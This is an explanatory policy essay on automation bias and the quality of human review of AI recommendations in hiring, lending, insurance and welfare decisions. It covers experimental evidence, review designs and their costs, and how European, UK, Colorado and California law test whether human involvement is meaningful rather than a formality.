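Software can also flag a risk without recommending a response. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, compared such flags with recommendations in a study of 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. They chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied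 whether he was Black or white and whether the summary identified him as Muslim.

Some participants had no AI. The others saw advice from either a biased or an unbiased model, worded either as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or only as a flag (the model had "flagged this call for risk of violence"). The researchers made the biased model by further training GPT-2, an early language model, on just 2,000 short sentences.

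Without AI, participants were no more likely to call the police for Black or Muslim men. With biased instructions, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 54% higher for Black men than for white men, and 49% higher for Muslim men than for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. If clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, for example, 54% higher odds would mean calling for about 40% of Black men. Among non-experts, the odds were 55% and 72% higher, so clinical experience gave little protection.

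When the flags were biased, neither clinicians' nor non-experts' decisions differed significantly by race or religion. But for the non-experts, this was probably because they had largely stopped using the AI. They followed instructions from both models, but neither model's flags clearly affected their decisions, so they didn't benefit from the good advice either.

The clinicians' results are more encouraging, because they disregarded the biased model's flags but still responded to the unbiased model's. But this doesn't show that they noticed the bias. The biased model called for the police more often overall, and Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have found this excessive. They might not resist a model that flagged a reasonable number of people, but the wrong ones.

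The experiment also can't rule out that flags pass on as much bias as instructions do. Among clinicians who saw biased flags, the odds of calling the police could plausibly be up to 65% higher for Black men.

A developer can easily change the wording. Pymetrics, for example, could have replaced "do not recommend" with a description of how an applicant played. *Owning Decisions* argues that descriptive systems leave more of the value judgement to the person but can still favour certain goals. A flag for violence, for instance, draws attention to the danger the man may pose but not to the danger the police may pose to him.

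### Deciding before seeing the AI

Some interfaces try to protect people's independent judgement by making them give their own answer first, or stop and think before accepting the AI's. Researchers call these designs *cognitive forcing functions*. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt routine thinking. It describes an experiment in which asking people why an AI's suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

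According to *AI Watchdog*, forcing functions also reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations when people make one-off decisions. But in an experiment it cites, with 373 people, on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. They worked least well for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. A pause gives people time to think but no new information, which may be why it does little to reduce a bias they can't see in a single case.

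Deciding first may also protect people less over time, as it did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces. Even so, recording a first decision lets the employer measure the AI's influence. Suppose recruiters initially choose 40% of group A and 40% of group B, but choose 48% and 32% after seeing the recommendations. The employer knows the gap came from the AI. Without the first decisions, high agreement with the AI is hard to interpret. The EDPS cites an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed it in 95% of cases. The officers might have reached the same conclusions on their own or deferred to the system.

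### Independent second review

The EDPS describes two ways of adding a second reviewer. In sequential review, the second person checks the first person's decision. In parallel review, both judge the case without knowing what the other decided.

Suppose each of two reviewers, working alone, would catch 20% of biased rejections, and an objection from either reopens the case. If they review in parallel and their mistakes are unrelated, they catch 1 − 0.8², or 36%. If they review in sequence, and the second thinks independently in only a quarter of cases and otherwise accepts the first decision, they catch 20% + (80% × 25% × 20%), or 24%. The second reviewer then adds only 4 percentage points, compared with 16 in parallel.

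Even 36% is too optimistic if both reviewers see the same biased recommendation, because they will tend to miss the same cases. At least one of them should work without seeing the recommendation, as in the arrangement *Beyond AI advice* proposes.

Reviewers may also become less attentive if they rarely find anything wrong. To keep airport screeners alert, software inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screeners whether they found them. An employer could add fictional applications from well-qualified people and have the system mark them down. The share that recruiters corrected would show how well they catch unfair rejections, which the AI Act doesn't require anyone to measure. Recruiters would have to spend some of their time on applicants who don't exist, and the employer would have to tell them about the practice, or they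 might stop trusting the system altogether.

### Time, authority and protection for people who disagree

An operator who notices a biased recommendation also needs the time and freedom to act on it. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme. Between 2016 and 2019, it compared recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two didn't match. Employees were responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Better warnings or explanations would probably have changed little.

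The EDPS recommends that organisations give staff stable contracts, healthy hours and enough time for the kind of judgement they have to make. Checking that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than deciding whether the driver has broken the law. Staff also need to know that they won't be penalised, openly or otherwise, for overriding the system. If something goes wrong, the organisation should examine the whole process, not just the person who made the last decision.

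*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of German consumer lending, shows how these conditions vary within a single bank. It draws on a discussion with 13 experts and interviews with 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. The banks' software rates each application with a traffic light. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, red means they should reject it, and yellow sends it to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently.

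HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary by the research institute behind the study, explains that front-desk staff have no authority to decide clear-cut cases, although they can sometimes arrange an exception. One adviser described a man who had accepted severance pay ten months before his pension started. A person could see that he was able to repay the loan, because the severance money would easily cover the gap, but the software treated him as having no income.

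The same discretion can hurt applicants. Another banker described colleagues who refused a sound business customer because another customer in the same industry had once defaulted. A bank that gives its staff more authority therefore has to check how they use it for different groups.

Incentives and fear also affect how staff use their authority. Züger and colleagues report that lenders may be more cautious if their bonuses depend on accurate forecasts rather than loan volume. Staff who fear serious consequences for a wrong decision may be less willing to depart from the system's recommendation.

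The fear is understandable, because an employee risks more by wrongly overriding the software than by wrongly following it. If she overrides a red light and the customer defaults, the loan file has her name on it. If she follows a biased red light and turns away a customer who would have repaid, the bank never finds out. Protection for staff who disagree with the software therefore has to cover reasonable overrides that turn out badly, or they will have good reason to follow it.

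Seniority can also affect whether a reviewer challenges an AI's answer. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 health professionals worried about AI that gives wrong answers with confidence. A consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor "may not feel able to question it".

Züger and colleagues recommend the yellow light to other industries because it directs attention to difficult cases. It is less useful against bias, since a system can give a biased result with high confidence, and an applicant who gets an unfair red light never reaches the analyst. Some staff also didn't know whether their software followed fixed rules or had learned from data, which HIIG says can lead them to accept its recommendations uncritically or to doubt them too much.

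The interviews identify plausible obstacles, but they don't show how much bias reviewers would catch if a bank removed those obstacles. None of the experiments described here varied the time per case or protected people who disagreed, even though an employer controls both.

### What a full review costs

Giving reviewers more time also adds the most to their workload of these measures. The positions in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications on average. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified résumé, to match the pace of real screening. At that rate, reading every application without AI would take a recruiter about 40 hours. They also cite a company that reported cutting its hiring time by 90% with AI screening. The same reduction in screening time here would save about 36 hours per position, leaving 4 for review.

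The table shows how much of that saving would remain under different kinds of review, in which recruiters judge the applications for themselves.

| Who gets a review | Applications | Minutes each | Review hours | Hours still saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | – | 0 | 36 |
| One in ten applicants, at random | 240 | 1 | 4 | 32 |
| The 5% that an audit finds most suspicious | 120 | 5 | 10 | 26 |
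| Everyone the AI rejects (41.8%) | 1,005 | 1 | 17 | 19 |
| Everyone the AI rejects (41.8%) | 1,005 | 2 | 33 | 3 |
| Everyone | 2,404 | 1 | 40 | −4 |
| Everyone, by two people separately | 2,404 | 1 per person | 80 | −44 |

A full independent review takes longer than screening without AI. Having recruiters decide on every application before seeing the AI's output takes just as long, because they have to read them all. An employer might still want the software if it improved decisions, but not to save time.

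Random sampling takes little work, but it mainly helps the employer learn about the system. The EDPS points out that sampling often happens after decisions have taken effect, and that errors that affect people outside the sample may never be corrected. It recommends checking high-risk and low-confidence cases more often and making sure the sample includes different groups.

Reviewing only the rejections, at one minute each, keeps about half the saving, but a minute may not be enough to notice anything. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the AI in the earlier hypothetical example rejects 500 people from A and 700 from B. A fair system would reject 600 from each, so 100 of the rejections in B are due to bias. Recruiters would need 20 hours to read all 1,200 rejected applications. If they caught one in five of the biased rejections, they would help 20 people, or one for each hour of reading,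 and miss the other 80. Correcting the model would help all 100 without any extra reading, if the employer knew about the bias and could get the developer to fix it.

Extra review is easier to justify when there are fewer cases and each one matters more. Most of the team discussions in the Colorado trial took less than 15 minutes, which is reasonable when the decision is whether to investigate a child's safety. A bank can also justify having two people separately assess an application for a €500,000 loan. That effort is much harder to justify for each of 2,404 job applications, so the applicants whom software rejects in the largest numbers are the least likely to get an independent review.

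## Can the law tell real review from a formality?

An employer that finds proper review too expensive can settle for the appearance of it. For an average position in the pymetrics data, the software would mark about 1,005 applicants "do not recommend". A recruiter would need 17 hours to spend a minute on each, but only 50 minutes to click "confirm" every three seconds. Where a law covers only decisions made solely by software, even this worthless review might exempt all 1,005 rejections, and the applicants would lose their right to a proper one.

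Article 22 of the GDPR creates this incentive in Europe, and courts there have responded by looking at what the human contributed. Colorado's new law goes further by making deployers produce evidence of that contribution.

### Two European rulings

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender turned down an applicant with a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

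If SCHUFA had been right, Article 22 might have protected nobody. The agency would have made no decision, and the lender could have pointed to an employee who had read the score. The lender also couldn't have explained the score, since it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023. It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low.

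After this ruling, having an employee at the end of the process is no longer enough to show that a decision wasn't automated. A developer of hiring software in the EU would also find it harder to argue, as Workday does in California, that only its customers make decisions. But the court didn't define "strongly". A lender that refuses nearly all applicants with low scores is covered, while one that refuses 70% of them could still argue that it isn't.

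Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. The company said that a specialist team in Kraków had examined the cases first, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. But in April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber hadn't shown the human involvement to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", partly because the company hadn't explained what qualifications or knowledge the staff had.

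This was a sensible way to handle the evidence, because drivers can't know what happened in an office in Kraków, whereas Uber could have produced training records, case notes or the employees. But the drivers had gone to court in 2020, and few people who lose a job or a loan can spend years finding out whether anyone read their file.

### The UK's test

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on *profiling*, the automated evaluation of traits such as someone's reliability or performance at work. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

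A token reviewer should therefore fail the test in Britain, as in Amsterdam. But the test matters less in Britain now, because the same act relaxed the old restriction on automated decisions. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the GDPR's three exceptions, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as ethnicity and health.

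The act doesn't specify how much time a reviewer needs or what she must read. It gives a bank in London a factor to consider when judging whether its recruiters' involvement is meaningful, but no list of requirements.

### What counts as review in Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced the state's 2024 AI act and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance, health care and public services. Someone who receives an unfavourable decision can ask for "meaningful human review", and the law lists five elements of that review.

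The reviewer must have authority to approve, change or override the decision. Employees like the German bank staff who couldn't override a red light don't qualify unless the bank gives them that authority.

The reviewer must consider "relevant, available primary evidence". For a job applicant, that would presumably mean the résumé, work samples or interview notes, not just the score calculated from them. The word "available" could matter a great deal, because if an employer collected only the results of online games, its reviewer might have little else to consider.

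She must be trained to conduct the review. The act doesn't say what the training should contain, so a short video might do.

The reviewer must not "default to the system output". This requirement is the most relevant to automation bias and the hardest to check, because a reviewer who thinks carefully and agrees with the software produces the same result as one who accepts its output without thinking.

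Finally, she needs enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the main factors behind it. The developer can keep its source code and model weights secret.

These requirements are more specific than those in the EU's AI Act, and the recruiter who clicks every three seconds would not meet them. But none requires the reviewer to know how often the software selects people from different groups. A reviewer could meet all five and still uphold a biased rejection because nothing in that one file looked wrong.

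The right also applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the act does not define. If each review takes 15 minutes and 5% of the 1,005 rejected applicants ask for one, the employer needs about 12 hours, which seems manageable. If half ask, the employer needs about 125 hours and could argue that this is unreasonable for one vacancy. Employers therefore have the best excuse for refusing reviews when their software rejects the most people.

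Tools that only summarise may fall outside the act. It excludes tools used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for a person to review in administrative processing. It also excludes summaries for human review if the system produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome.

Legislators had good reason not to regulate every use of a word processor, but their exclusions may also cover models that write biased summaries. One model played down women's needs in the English care summaries, even though those summaries contained no scores. A Colorado agency that used such a model to summarise benefit applications might not have to give applicants notice or a review. An applicant could argue that the model made an inference about her when it left something out, but the first exclusion doesn't depend on whether the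 tool makes inferences.

For at least three years, deployers must keep records that show compliance. The act's examples are version numbers, change logs and documents about changes made to reduce risks. They don't include how long a reviewer spent or what she read.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. New York's experience with complaint-driven enforcement suggests that this budget will support little enforcement.

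### If the recruiter saw the score

The definition of review matters only if the act covers the tool, which depends on whether the tool materially influenced the decision. Under the act, an output materially influences a decision if it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. An employer could easily say that its recruiters saw the scores but made up their own minds.

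The attorney general adopted rules on 19 November that put the burden of proof on the employer. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the main provision. If a tool produces a score, rank, classification or recommendation about someone, and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision, the output is "presumed to Materially Influence" that decision.

The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who made the decision. It can show, for example, that she independently analysed substantial information other than the output, had the time reasonably necessary to do so, and had the required authority and expertise. The employer can also point to a decision that went against the output.

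In a hiring example from the rules, a manager reads the candidates' work samples and interviews all of them, but she also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores while deciding. But she also looked at plenty of other evidence, so the employer can probably rebut the presumption if it can document her review. If it succeeds, the act doesn't cover this use of the tool, and a rejected candidate has no right under the act to an explanation or a second look.

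In the other version, the manager hires the person at the top of a ranked list without looking at anything else. Even if she had full authority to choose someone else, the employer has no independent analysis to show, so the presumption stands. The employer must then tell each rejected candidate within 30 days what role the tool played. A candidate who asks for human review must get a confirmation within 10 days and a result within 45, and AI "may not assist" in that review.

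Most hiring falls between these two versions. Suppose the software ranks 200 applicants, and the manager reads the work samples of the top ten and interviews them all. Her notes are good evidence that she judged those ten independently, but not that she judged the other 190, whom the ranking had excluded before she began. The rules' example avoids this problem because the manager interviews every candidate. Under the act's definition, the tool materially influenced the outcome for the 190, since "constraining" a decision is one of the ways an output can affect it. Interviewing the top ten carefully shouldn't exempt an employer from its duties to the other applicants.

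Hiding the score from the manager wouldn't necessarily help the employer either. It might avoid the presumption, but a tool that chooses whose applications she sees still affects the outcome, as the Dutch benefits model did when it sent claims to officials without showing them the scores.

### Objections from business and consumer groups

Business groups argue that the presumption confuses seeing a score with being influenced by it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a narrower test that stayed closer to the act. CCIA, a technology trade association, had objected earlier, in *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026), that Colorado's threshold was much lower than California's.

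Some evidence supports them, since seeing a score made little measurable difference in the admissions experiment. But the presumption only determines who must provide the evidence, and only the employer has any. Asking recruiters whether the score influenced them wouldn't be enough, since professionals' own accounts of their reliance on the AI were unreliable in the Joint Research Centre's study.

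Lenders wanted more ways to rebut the presumption. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, pointed out in its comments on the August draft that fixed policies, such as refusing anyone with a recent bankruptcy, often determine high-volume credit decisions. It asked for such policies, including minimum credit scores, to count as independent factors.

This is reasonable for a bankruptcy, which the lender can check, but much less so for a credit score, which is usually the output of another model. A lender could then show that one algorithm hadn't influenced its decision by proving that it had followed another, even though no person had judged the application.

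The other main complaint was that companies had too little time to comply. The rules were still not final in early December, less than a month before the act takes effect. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months after publication or a grace period. The attorney general's office had offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but he objected that this promise wouldn't be binding. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups raised similar concerns at the October hearing, along with possible conflicts with existing laws. A small lender could reasonably find that a few weeks is too little time to train reviewers and redesign its records.

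EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in calling for stronger rules than the draft contained. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, proposed that applicants should get the reasons for the decision in their own case and that deployers should record what reviewers actually considered. Without the reasons, an applicant has little to object to, and the reviewer may just read the same file again.

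Neither side's comments show how employers will respond. The law firm Proskauer advises them to consider changing how they use their tools so that the act doesn't apply. An employer could have managers gather and weigh more evidence of their own, which would help applicants. Or it could write a policy describing the score as a minor factor and change nothing else. Staney quotes another firm, Fisher Phillips, which warns clients that saying a human "made the final call" doesn't by itself rebut the presumption.

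### The xAI lawsuit and the pause on enforcement

Colorado can't yet enforce any of this. In April, Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged the 2024 act in federal court, and the US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI argued that the act violated free speech and equal protection, burdened trade between states and was too vague.

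The state agreed to a pause while legislators rewrote the law. *Minute Order* (US District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026) bars the attorney general from enforcing the old act or any replacement passed in the same session, and from opening investigations. The bar covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

The order delays enforcement and also protects deployers from later action over earlier violations. If the court refuses the injunction on 1 March 2027, the attorney general could act on violations that occur after 15 March, but the order would still protect an employer that had ignored review requests in January. Rejected applicants can sue under existing discrimination law in the meantime, though they can't sue under the new act.

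xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to file its request. If the adoption on 19 November counts as final, the deadline is 17 December, but Staney describes the rules as adopted and not yet final, so it may fall later. He reported on 3 December that enforcement was still on hold.

The company will probably have to change its case. It and the Justice Department had argued that the old act forced developers to embed "state-enforced orthodoxy" about diversity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). That argument largely targeted the duty to prevent discrimination, which the new act dropped. The complaint about vagueness could be easier to adapt, since "meaningful" and "commercially reasonable" are both open to dispute.

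### California's rules for companies and employers

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also begin to apply on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls California's and Colorado's thresholds "vastly different". California covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making (National Law Review), while Colorado requires only that the tool materially influence the decision.

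In California, a company can keep a tool outside these rules if a human is genuinely involved, which requires three things. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. The three-second recruiter would fail the second requirement.

The difference is clearest for a recruiter who reads a résumé and a score together and then decides. Under California's privacy rules, her employer can treat the tool as exempt if she meets the three conditions. Colorado presumes the tool is covered until the employer produces evidence about her review. Colorado's approach will catch more token reviews, but it creates paperwork for employers whose recruiters already review properly.

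California's SB 947, signed in September 2026 and in force from July 2027, is aimed at employers that let software discipline or dismiss workers. If a law only banned relying *solely* on software for such decisions, an employer could comply by adding a reviewer in name only, unless the law also specified what the reviewer must do. An earlier California bill, SB 7, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, specified this. If an employer relied primarily on software to dismiss someone, a person would have had to gather other relevant evidence, such as the worker's personnel file and supervisors' evaluations.

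Independent review should be easier for dismissals than for hiring. The employer already has years of evidence about the worker, and the worker can say what the software missed. She also knows she has lost her job, whereas an applicant who never hears back may not know she was assessed.

### Health insurers and the doctor's signature

Colorado's act leaves most decisions by insurers and health-care providers to other laws. Several states regulate insurance denials by specifying who must decide. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician with relevant expertise must make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own medical history. Since mid-2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to personally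 review such denials and use independent medical judgement.

These laws have a clear advantage over Colorado's right to review because a clinician must examine the case before the insurer refuses treatment, without waiting for the patient to complain. The patient's own doctor will also usually learn of the refusal and can recognise a bad reason for it.

But a licensed reviewer may still not read the file. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had matched treatments to diagnoses and passed the mismatches to doctors, who could sign the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the process applied only to simple claims and that the patients had already received the care. Even so, many states required doctors to review such refusals, and their signatures would have satisfied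 anyone who checked only whether a doctor had made the decision.

### Which records could prove a review

The Cigna case also shows that time logs are better for catching neglect than for demonstrating care. Nobody can assess a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so a very short time proves that no real review took place. A long time proves much less, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else, or the employer could have programmed the "confirm" button to stay inactive for two minutes. Time logs work better if reviewers don't know what length of time will attract attention.

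Software can also log which documents a reviewer opened. If she rejected an applicant without opening the résumé, the log is strong evidence against the employer. But reviewers who know about the log can open every document without reading it.

A written reason is harder to fake if it must cite something in the primary evidence that the software's output didn't mention. A recruiter who writes that the applicant managed a team of 12 at her last job has probably read the résumé, though a language model could also produce that sentence in seconds. Colorado's ban on AI assistance in requested reviews addresses this, but an investigator would struggle to prove that AI wrote a three-line note. Interviewing the reviewer about a few of her decisions might reveal more than reading all her notes.

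The most useful record is probably a judgement the reviewer makes before seeing the AI's output. Ogletree Deakins (2026), a law firm, lists this among the evidence that Colorado's August draft would have accepted. The system would have to time-stamp and store the judgement before showing the output. Reviewers could get around this by entering "undecided" every time or by asking a colleague for the output.

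Overrides are easy to count and perhaps the easiest evidence of real review to fake. Colorado accepts a decision against the AI's output as evidence, so employers have a reason to produce some. An employer could tell recruiters to advance one low-scoring applicant per vacancy to an interview, where a manager would reject her anyway. The records would then suggest independent judgment, even though no applicant's chance of getting the job had changed.

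Planting test cases among the real applications gives the strongest evidence of whether human review is more than a formality. But an employer that ran the test could make the errors obvious or give the cases only to its best staff. A regulator could prevent this by supplying the cases itself, though the work would require more than the equivalent of 0.4 of a full-time employee.

No single record is enough to show that a review was real, but faking several consistently takes effort. A reviewer who must record a first judgement, cite the evidence and watch for test cases might find it easier to do the review than to fake it. Checking for bias also requires records of each applicant's group.

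### Why override rates mislead

The table shows why a regulator would be mistaken to look at the override rate alone. Each hypothetical reviewer receives 1,000 recommendations to accept or reject someone, so overriding a correct recommendation always creates an error.

| Reviewer | Errors by the AI | Overrides | AI errors corrected | New errors added | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
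| Careful, with a poor system | 40 | 50 | 32 | 18 | 26 |
| Overrides at random, with a poor system | 40 | 50 | 2 | 48 | 86 |
| Careful, with a good system | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Never looks, with a good system | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The first two reviewers both override 5% of recommendations, but one removes a third of the errors and the other more than doubles them. The last two have override rates close to zero, although only one of them actually checks the recommendations. A low rate may come from blind trust or a good system, and a high rate may come from vigilance, carelessness or prejudice. Kentucky's judges, for example, overrode recommendations often and widened the racial gap.

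Regulators can still use override rates to decide which reviewers to inspect. A reviewer whose rate drops from 6% to zero after a new speed target is worth inspecting, as is one who overrides favourable recommendations mainly for one group. But a legal minimum rate would do harm. If the law required 5%, the careful reviewer with the good system would have to make at least 46 more changes. Nearly all of them would be wrong, because only one error is left to fix.

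### People who never ask for a review

In Colorado, people must request a review to get one, and the same is true of many of the safeguards in Europe. Suppose the hypothetical biased AI rejects 700 of 1,000 people in group B, when a fair system would have rejected 600. If 5% of the rejected people request a review, about five of the 35 requests will come from the 100 people rejected because of the bias. Reviewers who recognise one in five biased rejections will help one person. Even perfect reviewers would help only about five, because the other 95 did not request a review.

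Colorado's notices should lead to more requests for review, because applicants will learn that a tool played a role. But they won't learn that the tool recommended equally qualified people from another group. The person with the most to gain from a review may think she wasn't good enough and not ask for one, while a confident applicant with a weaker case asks.

Others won't receive any notice. The act excludes "search" from the decisions it covers, so a past applicant may never hear about a vacancy if a recruiter's search tool leaves them out of its results. An older woman whose care summary leaves out half her difficulties may get some help without knowing that a man with the same needs would have got more.

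A deployer could reach some of these people by giving the same full review to a random sample of cases where nobody complained, then comparing the results by group. Colorado's act doesn't require this.
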